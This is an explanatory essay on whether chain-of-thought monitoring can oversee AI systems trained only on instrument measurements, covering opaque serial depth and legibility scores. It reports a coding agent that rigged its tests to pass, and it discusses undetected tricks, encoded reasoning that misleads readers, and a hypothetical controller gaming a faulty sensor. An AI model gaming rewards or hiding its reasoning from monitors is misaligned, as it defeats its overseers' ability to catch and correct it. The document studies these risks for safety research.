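# Readable reasoning as a safety premise, and oversight of AI systems trained only on measurements

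## Chains of thought, monitors and models trained on measurements

An AI system's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor, which may be a person or a second program, reads this text and flags anything that looks like misbehaviour. Developers can use the method on today's large language models because those models learned from enormous amounts of human writing and do much of their harder reasoning in ordinary words.

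Some AI models of the weather, galaxies and industrial machinery learn only from instrument measurements, and some of them share their architecture and training objective with language models. They write no chain of thought, so a monitor that works by reading one can't be used on them. Whether people could oversee such a system if it became highly capable, and on what evidence, depends on what makes language models readable.

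### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. Its training consists of one task, repeated over a huge body of text. The model receives the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises the loss

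L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after seeing the first. Meaning appears nowhere in the formula. The model lowers its loss by picking up whatever regularities help, and in human text those include grammar, facts and the way people set out an argument. Developers call this stage pretraining.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model produces probabilities for the next token. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the input for the next round. The model's context length is the maximum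 number of tokens it can take in at once. Anyone inspecting this process can read the tokens, but the activations look like long columns of decimals.

### Reasoning models and their monitors

A reasoning model goes through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Each attempt is a chain of thought followed by an answer or a series of actions. The reward often depends only on the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, in which case nobody grades the chain of thought.

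Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the chain of thought to activations because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded result. Both may therefore contain things that would reduce the reward if they appeared in the final output, such as an intent to misbehave. Unlike activations, the chain of thought is usually readable by people, which Korbak and colleagues attribute largely to pretraining on human language. An automated monitor can also read it and flag a response, which the developer can then block, replace with a safer action or investigate further.

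In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a coding agent that had to repair a small code repository during training. In its chain of thought, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be "Hard". It then wrote that it could "fudge" the job by making the verification function return "true" every time. GPT-4o, a much weaker language model that was monitoring the run, could catch this because the agent had written its plan in English.

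Baker and colleagues also measured how much seeing the chain of thought helped a monitor. Two tricks had spread through nearly all the training environments in that run. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. A monitor that saw the chain of thought along with the agent's actions flagged 95% of these cases, compared with 60% when it saw only actions and final outputs. For the early exit alone, the figures were 93% and 40%. Both tricks were crude enough for a simple text search to find afterwards, so the researchers knew what the monitors had missed. The figures don't measure how many subtler tricks got past both monitors, and the researchers concede that there may be many.

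### The same objective on instrument readings

Next-item prediction also works on sequences of measurements. If a thermometer reports once a minute, a model can learn to predict the next reading from the ones before it. A language model gives a probability to each possible token, whereas this kind of model can output a single number, x̂, and training can penalise the squared error (x − x̂)². If the prediction is interpreted as a bell curve of fixed width centred on x̂, the loss above, −log p, equals the squared error apart from a constant factor and a constant term, so minimising one minimises the other.

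Astronomers built AstroPT, the transformer studied in *What AstroPT knows about galaxies* (Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), to resemble a large language model. They cut each galaxy image into an ordered sequence of patches, which the model treats as tokens. An earlier version, which the Euclid space telescope's collaboration used for *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), learned to predict the next patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Duraphe and colleagues trained theirs on 8.7 million galaxy images, some versions by next-patch prediction and others by masked training, in which the model fills in hidden patches from the visible ones around them. AstroPT has layers and activations like a language model, but when the next-patch version continues a sequence, it produces more patches of a galaxy image rather than text.

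### SensOFormer, a model of particle accelerators

A particle accelerator has thousands of components that must work together, including magnets, vacuum pumps, power supplies and the radio-frequency cavities that accelerate the beam. Operators monitor them through telemetry, the stream of readings from sensors. In *SensOFormer*, Rautela and Scheinker (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory present what they believe is the first foundation model for this telemetry. A foundation model is pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

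The pretraining data came from five facilities, including Los Alamos's own accelerator and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The Los Alamos portion has 4,250 records, each with 10,000 time steps and between one and 1,754 channels, where a channel is the output of one sensor. The collider's beam-loss monitors supplied 66 channels over more than half a million time steps in each of two years. The data included no text. For each channel at each time step, the model receives two numbers, the reading and a flag that marks whether the training procedure has hidden that reading.

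Before training, Rautela and Scheinker rescale each channel within each window of 1,024 time steps so that its visible values run from 0 to 1. This removes the physical units, so a voltage and a temperature can be told apart only by the shape of their curves and how they move with the other channels. The order of the channels also carries no information, by design, because the set of sensors changes over time and differs between facilities.

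The model is trained to reconstruct hidden readings, mainly under a squared-error penalty. For each window, the training procedure hides readings in one of four ways: scattered points, most of the channels at one instant, much of one channel's history, or a solid block of channels and times. It also adds slight noise to many of the visible readings. Rautela and Scheinker considered next-step prediction but decided against it because accelerator data do not form one sequence with one natural pace. The beam moves at nearly the speed of light, while the cooling system drifts slowly. They also preferred filling gaps because recovering lost readings was one of the main practical tasks.

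The first use is gap filling, and the second is fault detection. To detect faults, the researchers froze the pretrained model and trained a small classifier on top of it with labelled examples of normal and faulty operation. They tested it on 21 runs in which experimenters had gradually disturbed a high-voltage power system. The largest version, with about 80 million parameters, gave a sufficiently early and accurate warning in all 21 runs, while the best earlier method did so in 20. The gain was clearer in a third use, naming the type of fault in a superconducting cavity, where the smallest version reached 84% accuracy and earlier neural networks reached 74%.

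With 15% of readings hidden, the largest version of SensOFormer had an average error of about 1.7 on Los Alamos data from the pretraining years and about 6.7 on data from 2025, which it had not seen. These averages mix sensors with different units, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much performance fell. Rautela and Scheinker read the rise in error as a sign that the sensor statistics, operating conditions or available channels had shifted. They tested SensOFormer only offline, on archived data, and it does not control an accelerator.

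Other fields have similar models, some of them larger. *OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype at the US weather agency NOAA that predicts what satellites, weather balloons, aircraft and surface stations will measure over the next twelve hours. The team trained it on readings from 2015 to 2023, following the example of *GraphDOP* (2024), a European model that also learned from observations alone. In astronomy, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) built *AION-1* by converting images, spectra and catalogue measurements of stars and galaxies into tokens and training models of up to 3.1 billion parameters on them. Neither the OCELOT team nor the AION-1 team lists any text among its training data.

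In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe SensorFM, a wearable-health model they pretrained at Google on unlabelled sensor signals from five million people, again with no text. They added language models only later, to write programs that turn SensorFM's internal representations into health predictions and to explain those predictions to users. The explanations users receive therefore come from a separately trained language model rather than from SensorFM.

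### A cooling plant

A simpler, invented example makes the oversight problem easier to follow. A cooling plant logs 200 channels of temperature, flow, pressure and valve position once a minute. A transformer with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a context of 4,096 tokens is trained only on these logs. Each token is one snapshot of all 200 readings, so the context covers 4,096 minutes, or a little over 68 hours. By the usual rule of thumb (12 × layers × width²), the model has about 300 million parameters, which makes it larger than SensOFormer and about the size of the smallest AION-1 model.

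In one version, the model takes the snapshots so far and predicts all 200 readings in the next one. That prediction then becomes part of the input, as if the instruments had reported it, and the model predicts the minute after. Sixty rounds give a forecast of the plant's next hour, called a rollout. A language model writes a paragraph the same way, with words in place of snapshots.

In the other version, the model chooses valve settings. It learns from the archived logs by reinforcement learning, with a reward calculated from the readings. The reward is high when temperatures stay inside a permitted band and the pumps move little water. This reward depends on outcomes, as it does for the coding agent that tampered with its tests, but the controller takes in snapshots and outputs valve settings without writing anything first.

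The engineers keep a list that identifies channel 37 as the temperature of the water returning from the building. That list is not part of the training data, so the model has only the column of numbers. Nobody has a similar list for the activations the model computes between input and output. There are 24,576 of these for each snapshot, counting 1,024 for each of 24 layers, or roughly 100 million over a full context.

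Suppose the controller closes a bypass valve halfway at three in the morning, although no temperature has changed. It may have learned from years of logs that the building's demand rises soon afterwards. It may equally have learned that one badly placed sensor reads low when the flow drops, so that closing the valve improves its score without cooling anything. The command in the log would be the same in both cases. When GPT-4o monitored the coding agent, it could read a sentence in the agent's chain of thought. What could an overseer of the cooling plant read, before the valve moves, to tell which of the two reasons was behind the command?

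## The four conditions behind a readable chain of thought

GPT-4o could catch the coding agent in its chain of thought because four things were true at once:

1. The agent wrote some of its reasoning out before it acted.
2. It used words in the sense that people give them.
3. The steps it wrote down were steps that led to the rigged test.
4. The monitor could read English.

The four conditions have different causes. A transformer's architecture leads the model to write out its steps. Human text gives the words their meaning and makes them readable to the monitor. Whether the written steps drive the answer depends partly on how hard the task is and partly on habit. A developer who replaces text with instrument readings therefore removes some of these conditions but not others.

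### Why a transformer has to write things down

In a transformer, information can move up through the layers and forward along the sequence, but it can't move down. Suppose a 24-layer model computes an intermediate result in layer 20. Only four layers remain that can use it, for this token or any later one. For further processing, the result has to return to layer 1, and it can only get there through the sampled token.

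Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person who solves a problem at a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time. In symbols, if Sₖ is the text after k rounds and M is the model, then

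Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ attaches the new token to the end. Transformers do store earlier activations to save time, but the model could compute exactly the same numbers again from the tokens, so the store adds no information.

Each token a language model generates carries little information back to the model's first layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) lists the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model. Its vocabulary has 262,144 (2¹⁸) tokens, so one token can carry back at most 18 bits. The model uses a list of 1,152 numbers to choose that token, and most of the information in the list goes no further. An architecture that fed the whole list back would have much less need of words. The paper uses the term "opaque serial depth" for a separate quantity, the amount of computation that fits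 between one token and the next.

Nothing in this argument mentions language. The wiring pushes long calculations through the model's output vocabulary, whatever that vocabulary contains.

### Why the words keep their ordinary meaning

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, to show that such output need not be readable. A program can compute each number from the ones before it. The sixth is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. If the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads back, its working becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This misleads a reader but works just as well for the computation. A language model could in principle do something similar with whole sentences.

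Language models mostly use words with their ordinary meanings, and Korbak and colleagues attribute this to a "natural language prior" learned in pretraining. The argument is that models are pretrained to predict the next word, and what people write next depends on what the earlier words meant to them. After "the tank held 40 litres and we drained 15, so there were", the likely continuation is "25 left". A model that treated "drained" as "added" would expect 55, and its loss would go up on this and every other passage about draining. Over an enormous number of sentences, training pushes the model towards processing words in a way that matches how people use them.

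When a model writes a chain of thought, it uses the same parameters to produce each new word and to process the words it has already written. If it writes that 25 litres remain, it will therefore normally use that amount in the rest of the calculation.

Later training can make a chain of thought less readable, because reinforcement learning rewards it for leading to the right result whether or not anyone can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat an intermediate step as readable only if training directly optimised it to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and other incentives had little influence on it.

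Brown-Cohen and colleagues grade six cases, roughly from most to least readable. The chain of thought of a model that has had only pretraining and instruction tuning meets both criteria. Text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and revise it over several rounds, come next, because training rewards each round for imitating text. Reasoning models are third. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining still outweighs reinforcement learning in today's chains of thought, but they expect that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change this. Next come chains that pass on a blend of several possible tokens, and then chains that pass on raw vectors, whose readability depends on how developers trained them. Ordinary activations come last, since no part of training pushes them to resemble language.

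In doubtful cases, researchers can replace the written steps with paraphrases that mean the same to a person and check whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the model may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning. Unfamiliar phrasing can also lower performance by itself, so researchers first retrain the model lightly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human text doesn't guarantee human meanings. People write about the results of experiments, so their text carries traces of physical law, and a model could in principle learn regularities from it that no person understands yet. They consider this effect small enough to neglect, but in an instrument log, such physical regularities make up almost the whole training signal.

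### Whether the written steps drive the answer

A model might write clear English that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a closer connection, which they call the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Necessity applies to hard tasks, which the model can't finish inside its layers, so some of the steps it needs must appear in the text. Propensity is the tendency to write reasoning out even when the model could manage without doing so. Korbak (2025) reported in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that language models often fail to keep information out of their chains of thought even when instructed to.

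Necessity gives the better assurance, but only for acts that take a lot of reasoning. To copy its own parameters to an outside server without anyone noticing, a model would probably have to work through many dependent steps, while deleting a file takes hardly any. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning, and how much of the success of monitoring so far came from necessity rather than propensity. Even on a hard task, the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

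There is much evidence that chains of thought leave things out. Levy and colleagues collect studies in which the text omitted factors that affected the answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered correctly. They infer that people should stop reading the text as an explanation at all. A program that computed two Catalan numbers per round and wrote down only the second would be correct every time, but its written working would have gaps.

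Korbak thinks critics overstate the problem because they often test on tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought. He cites research from the evaluation group METR and from Google DeepMind suggesting that the chain of thought becomes more faithful to the model's reasoning as tasks get harder. The two positions are partly compatible. A chain of thought that omits steps explains the reasoning poorly, but it can still be good evidence about the steps it includes, and a monitor fails only when a step it needs is missing.

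### A monitor that can read the language

GPT-4o could read the coding agent's reasoning without a specially built translator because both models had learned from human text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats monitoring as a question of transfer, meaning whether a representation learned for one task can support another. The agent's sentences helped it repair code, and GPT-4o could use the same sentences to look for cheating.

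*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes mathematically what a monitor needs. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. The conditional mutual information I(Z; O | X) measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about O for someone who already has X. If it is zero, reading the chain of thought doesn't help predict the output. A positive value is necessary but not enough, because a real monitor can't decode everything an ideal one could. People and monitors already know how to decode English, but a reader who doesn't know about the extra 10 in the disguised Catalan numbers will draw the wrong conclusions, even though those numbers hold exactly as much information as the plain ones.

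### The cooling plant under the same conditions

The hypothetical cooling-plant model has the same architecture as a language model, and its forecasting version also has the same training objective. That version differs from a language model only in its training data, so comparing the two isolates what the text contributed.

Long calculations in a rollout still have to pass through the output, which is now a snapshot of 200 readings. If the plant records each reading to one part in 4,096 (12 bits), a snapshot can carry 2,400 bits, more than a hundred times as much as a Gemma token. A bigger change is that the plant model has nowhere to do rough work. A language model can write a thousand words about a hard question and ten about an easy one before it answers, but the plant model produces one snapshot for each minute of plant time, and every snapshot is part of the forecast.

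The numbers in those snapshots have a meaning that people share. Training pulled each predicted reading towards the value the instrument later reported, much as training on human writing pulls predicted words towards the ones people wrote. If the engineers' list identifies channel 112 as the temperature of the gas leaving a compressor, a generated value of 87 in that channel is a prediction that the gas will reach 87 degrees. The predicted readings also affect what the model generates next, so changing the 87 to 70 would probably change the rest of the forecast hour.

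Finding a monitor is harder. An engineer with the list can read a snapshot, and a simple program can compare it with a safety limit. A second model trained on the same logs could judge whether a snapshot is likely. But it could not have learned to tell an honest valve movement from a trick, because the logs don't label either one, whereas GPT-4o's training data included many descriptions of cheating.

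The forecasting version meets these conditions better than one might expect, but the controller doesn't. The controller's last layer outputs each valve command after a single pass, and its earlier commands return to it only as valve positions and their effects on the water. It learned those commands from reward, with no human writing to imitate. Anybody can read "bypass valve to 50%", but the command doesn't explain why the controller chose it, which was the point in doubt.

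### Readable states and readable reasons

A forecast of 87 degrees doesn't show the engineers why the model predicts it. The model may be responding to the slow rise in pressure that comes with a dirty condenser, in which case the engineers would clean the condenser. It may be repeating a pattern from earlier Tuesdays, and they would do nothing. Or it may be extending a drift in the thermometer, which they would replace. The forecast is 87 in all three cases, and the model's predictions for the minutes leading up to it are only more temperatures.

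Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a text diffusion model whose first draft reads "The answer is 8" and whose next reads "The answer is 7". A reader can tell that the model's best guess changed, but would have to do more work to find out why. They point out that the natural-language prior makes only the content of such intermediate values understandable. A language model's chain of thought usually offers more because the model also imitates the way people reason in writing.

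The most important thing missing from a sensor-trained model's data is people's reasons for what they did. Human text is full of reasons, in proofs, repair manuals, court judgments and long forum arguments, and a model trained on it lowers its loss by reproducing the steps people write between a question and its answer. Sensor logs don't contain these steps. If an engineer opened a valve because a pump sounded wrong, the log records only the new valve position. Her reason stayed in her head, or in a maintenance book that nobody added to the training data. A model that imitated the log perfectly would therefore produce more log entries, without the reasons behind them.

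Protein researchers have run into the same gap. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, built a model that takes readings from a mass spectrometer and writes out the chain of amino acids in the sample. Its vocabulary originally consisted of the 20 amino acids, which cannot express "I am wrong". Zhang and colleagues define a language's expressiveness as the set of meanings its valid sequences can carry, and they rank the protein vocabulary far below English. To let the model correct itself, they added a token that signals reflection and constructed examples of its use. In one method, they inserted a random amino acid at a random position, followed by the new token and then the correct amino acid. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) makes a similar point about chess, that a model whose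 tokens stand only for moves cannot describe the board.

Two symbols are enough to encode any English text, so a small vocabulary can't be the whole obstacle. A string of amino acids or temperatures could carry a message if the writer and the reader had agreed on a code. Language models learn such a shared code from human writing, but sensor data don't contain one. If developers gave the cooling-plant controller some spare channels for rough work and rewarded only the outcome, it might well learn to use them. Its notes would probably be in a code that nobody else had learned, like the disguised Catalan numbers.

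A system that gives no reasons can still plan well. In *Visual Planning* (2025), models plan routes by generating a sequence of images, each showing the next state, with no text. The researchers report a 27% improvement in exact-match scores over planning in language across three navigation tasks. A person can check in the images that a route never crosses a wall, so the missing reasons do little harm. They matter more in the cooling plant, because a picture of the bypass valve doesn't show which of the two possible reasons led to its closing.

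### Scores for legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who set the task can follow the chain of thought without help. Coverage measures whether it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer without adding any non-trivial step. A language model assigns both scores, and the main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

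They grade only tasks hard enough to require a chain of thought, because on an easy task the model may write its reasoning after it has already settled on an answer. They also discard wrong answers, so that a model's confusion on questions it can't solve doesn't lower its readability score.

One of their examples is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. An answer that cites the Pythagorean theorem and works through the calculation gets full marks for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The arithmetic alone, √(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5, gets 4 for legibility but 3 for coverage, because it omits the theorem.

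Five reasoning models available in 2025 averaged between 97% and just under 100% of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage, on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Most of the lapses were in coverage. The grader found chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 that lacked most of the required calculations, and some from Qwen3 235B that seemed to conceal a guess at a crucial step. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how models behave by default. A model that tried to mislead its readers would need separate tests. The standard also depends on the grader, since a more capable one may accept a chain of thought that skips steps obvious to the grader.

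Neither score can be applied to a telemetry stream, because both grade text that comes before an answer. The controller writes no such text, and the forecaster outputs only an answer. Treating the first 59 minutes of a forecast as the working and the sixtieth as the answer would give a coverage score that mostly measured how smoothly temperatures change. Coverage would look high because an engineer could often guess the last snapshot by continuing the curves. The line of arithmetic about the triangle lost a point for leaving out the theorem, and a column of predicted temperatures leaves out the arithmetic as well.

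### Hopes that rest on readable reasoning

Some of the more optimistic arguments about advanced AI depend on these conditions holding. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called language-model agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He meant agents made of many language-model calls, each of which solves a task people can understand and passes on its result in a form they can read. At each step the model predicts what a person would do, so it tends to avoid sub-plans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to specify a measurable goal that the agent might exploit.

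Christiano also argued that good agents of this type would reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models. He thought this would considerably reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. He contrasted these agents with systems that developers optimise end to end, and traced most existing worries about an AI takeover to black-box optimisation.

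The coding agent exploited a measurable goal, but it first wrote its plan in English. The cooling-plant controller also has a measurable goal, and it has learned nothing about what people would approve of.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a related case in a 2023 essay about "language agents". Such an agent stores its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files as ordinary sentences, and a program feeds the relevant ones to a language model, which writes the next plan. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where one agent started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the others for their votes. Anyone who opened its files could read its goal and its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the underlying language model is still hard to interpret, but point out that the same is true of the neurons behind a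 person's plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on the benefit, starting from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if artificial general intelligence arrives. The figure is a product of several probabilities. If language agents cut two of these to a tenth of their value and halve another, the result is about 0.05%. If the cuts are instead 50%, 50% and 25%, it is about 1.9%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly forty, so the answer depends almost entirely on the size of the cuts assumed. The calculations can therefore only be illustrations, which is how Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present them.

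The essay also addresses the worry that written reasoning may leave out what drove an answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the best-known demonstration relied on prompts that hinted at the answer, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts. Their point about GPT-4 is less convincing now, because Levy and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found such omissions.

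For contrast, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Gato, a transformer trained on text, images and games, whose actions they consider hard to explain in terms of reasons. They think the future would be much less safe if sophisticated successors to Gato acted on the physical world without first stating their plans in language. Gato's training data included text, so on their view including some human writing isn't enough, and the system also has to put its plan into words before it acts.

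In his talk, Korbak recalled that ten years earlier he and others in the field believed AI agents would be black-box networks reasoning in high-dimensional vector spaces. People would have had to supervise them by their behaviour alone, with no insight into their goals, beliefs or plans. "But we were lucky", he said, because the field ended up with models that learned from natural language and reason in it before they act. The controller at the cooling plant doesn't reason in language, so its engineers must judge it by what its valves do.

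## How much computation passes between readable points

A transformer can run a calculation internally for only so many steps before it has to appear in the output. Opaque serial depth measures this limit. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps that passes through no readable point, meaning a place where the information takes a form people can understand.

### Counting steps in a circuit

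Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit. Numbers enter on input wires, and each gate performs one simple operation and passes on the result. A gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, so a network can do a lot of arithmetic and still be shallow.

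Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For example, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output needs nine levels in total. The first hidden layer needs two levels, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply the unit's activation function. The second needs four: one to multiply, two to add four products, and one for the activation function. The output needs three.

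Many circuits can compute the same function, and the function's depth is the depth of the shallowest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits of enormous size, since a lookup table covering every possible input could otherwise replace any network. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so researchers write down one circuit, count its levels and report that count as an upper bound.

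Opaque serial depth is measured by joining all the passes that produce an answer into one large circuit and marking some of its nodes as interpretable, always including the overall inputs and outputs. The depth is the length of the longest path from one marked node to another with no marked node in between.

For a transformer with L layers, width d and a sequence of S tokens, all of them readable, the depth grows in proportion to

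L(log S + log d).

The bound for Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model with 62 layers, is 11,322 + 20 log₂ S. At the model's maximum context of about 128,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the context would add only 20 steps.

If a model instead takes n intermediate steps that nobody can read, nothing restarts the count between them, and the depth grows in proportion to

L × n × (log S + log d).

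Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive this for models that feed their last activations back into the first layer instead of a token. Some designs have no such limit. If a model can store activations in a lasting memory, process them further in a later session and store the result again, the hidden chain can keep growing for as long as people use the model.

Depth matters for oversight because complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits can't solve certain problems, including some kinds of planning in which each action changes the situation for the next. A network with little opaque depth should therefore struggle to work out an elaborate plan without revealing some of it at readable points. Opaque depth is only an upper limit on the serial computation between those points, and a trained model may use very little of it.

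### A rule for what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which nodes get a mark, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that they have no clean definition. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted a figure that a company could calculate before training a model, from its architecture and training plan. In their version, a node counts as readable, or "natural-language-rooted", only under three conditions:

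1. The developers initialised the model by training it to imitate human-understandable media, and the node's outputs began as samples of that imitation.
2. They have not expanded the output space. Virtually every token the node can produce got its meaning from the initial training, apart from a few markers with an assigned meaning, such as "end of text".
3. They have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.

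The second condition excludes abstract chains of thought, which use newly added tokens with no prior meaning, and models that pass on raw vectors. The third mainly closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could take a model that reasons in activations, convert the activations into English-looking text and back at every step, and claim that the model reasons in English. A natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, could be used this way if its developers trained it hard enough to preserve every detail.

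Sheffield and colleagues also say that training must not send error signals backwards through the tokens (backpropagation), a requirement they think the three conditions already imply. Doing so would push the tokens towards whatever helped the next layer, and those changes need not have any meaning a person could recognise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a node, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish, because the rule depends on where the tokens came from. A company could therefore truthfully report a low depth for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this in exchange for a figure that is available before training, and they want companies to test the finished chain of thought separately.

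They also allow more powerful gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a single gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and apply an activation function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need three levels for that. Partly for this reason, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 in the earlier paper to 1,954 in the later one.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

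depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. It assumes the usual proportions inside each layer and attention over the whole context. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 1,976, close to their detailed count even though that model departs from both assumptions.

### The depth of the cooling-plant model

The invented cooling-plant model has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a context of 4,096 snapshots. The base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 10 and 12, so each layer contributes 4 × 10 + 12 + 17 = 69 steps, and one pass through the model has a depth of 24 × 69 = 1,656 steps.

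Suppose the forecasting version generates 1,000 snapshots, covering nearly 17 hours of the plant's future. The opaque serial depth stays at 1,656 if every snapshot counts as readable, but rises to 1,000 × 1,656 = 1,656,000 if none does. The higher figure is nearly 100 times the maximum of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues count for open-weight models that reason in text.

Neither paper applies the measure to instrument readings, so this calculation extends their work and is not one of their results. The papers use different gate sets, so the 1,656 can be compared with the 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B but not with the 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

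The formula does not depend on training data, so a language model with the same dimensions would also have a depth of 1,656 between tokens. The whole factor of 1,000 comes from a judgement about whether people can understand a predicted row of temperatures and pressures. This question mostly does not arise for the accelerator model SensOFormer, because it reconstructs all the hidden readings in a window in one pass, without generating intermediate steps.

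The controller needs only one pass for each valve command, so if each minute's decision counts as a separate run, its depth is also 1,656. By this measure it looks as reassuring as a small language model, although it never writes down its reasons. The low depth suggests that the controller can't work through a very long plan between readings. But it could still learn to exploit the badly placed sensor, as could a much shallower network, because exploiting a sensor that reads low doesn't take a long chain of reasoning.

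### The same judgement in a released model

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model that revises each block of text up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the draft's tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens there. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software to calculate a depth of 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. The corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time, has a depth of 21,235. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so 608,016 is a worst case, roughly three times the depth normal use would give.

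The researchers then tested which figure was more accurate. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% in each blended vector, and the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science questions. They then compared the remaining tokens with the finished text for 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of those tokens matched, or closely resembled, the final word at that position or one nearby. This supports the lower figure, because most of what the model carried forward was candidate words for its own text. The rest could still hold something else, and Engels and colleagues warn that a model trained differently might give a different result.

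### Whether a sensor log is human-understandable

Sheffield and colleagues interpret "human-understandable media" broadly, to include text, code, images, audio and JSON files (a plain-text format for structured data). A digital sound recording is a long list of air-pressure readings from a microphone, so being a list of numbers doesn't disqualify a temperature log. If the log qualifies, the forecaster seems to meet all three conditions. Its developers trained it to imitate logs, it still produces the same 200 readings, and it treats its own predictions as further entries in the log.

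People can hear a recording or recognise a photograph without a key, and a JSON file normally labels each value with a name somebody chose, but nobody can read the plant's log without the engineers' list. Accelerator telemetry is similar because, as Rautela and Scheinker point out, a channel's identity lies in the sensor's metadata, physical location and subsystem.

Some machine records fall between human writing and pure measurements. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 60-million-parameter model trained to predict how efficiently Google's computing clusters use their resources. The model started from random parameters, with no earlier training on books or websites, and read system data such as configuration files and logs as text. Such files are usually full of setting names and error messages that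 engineers wrote, so a model trained only on machine records can still pick up some human vocabulary.

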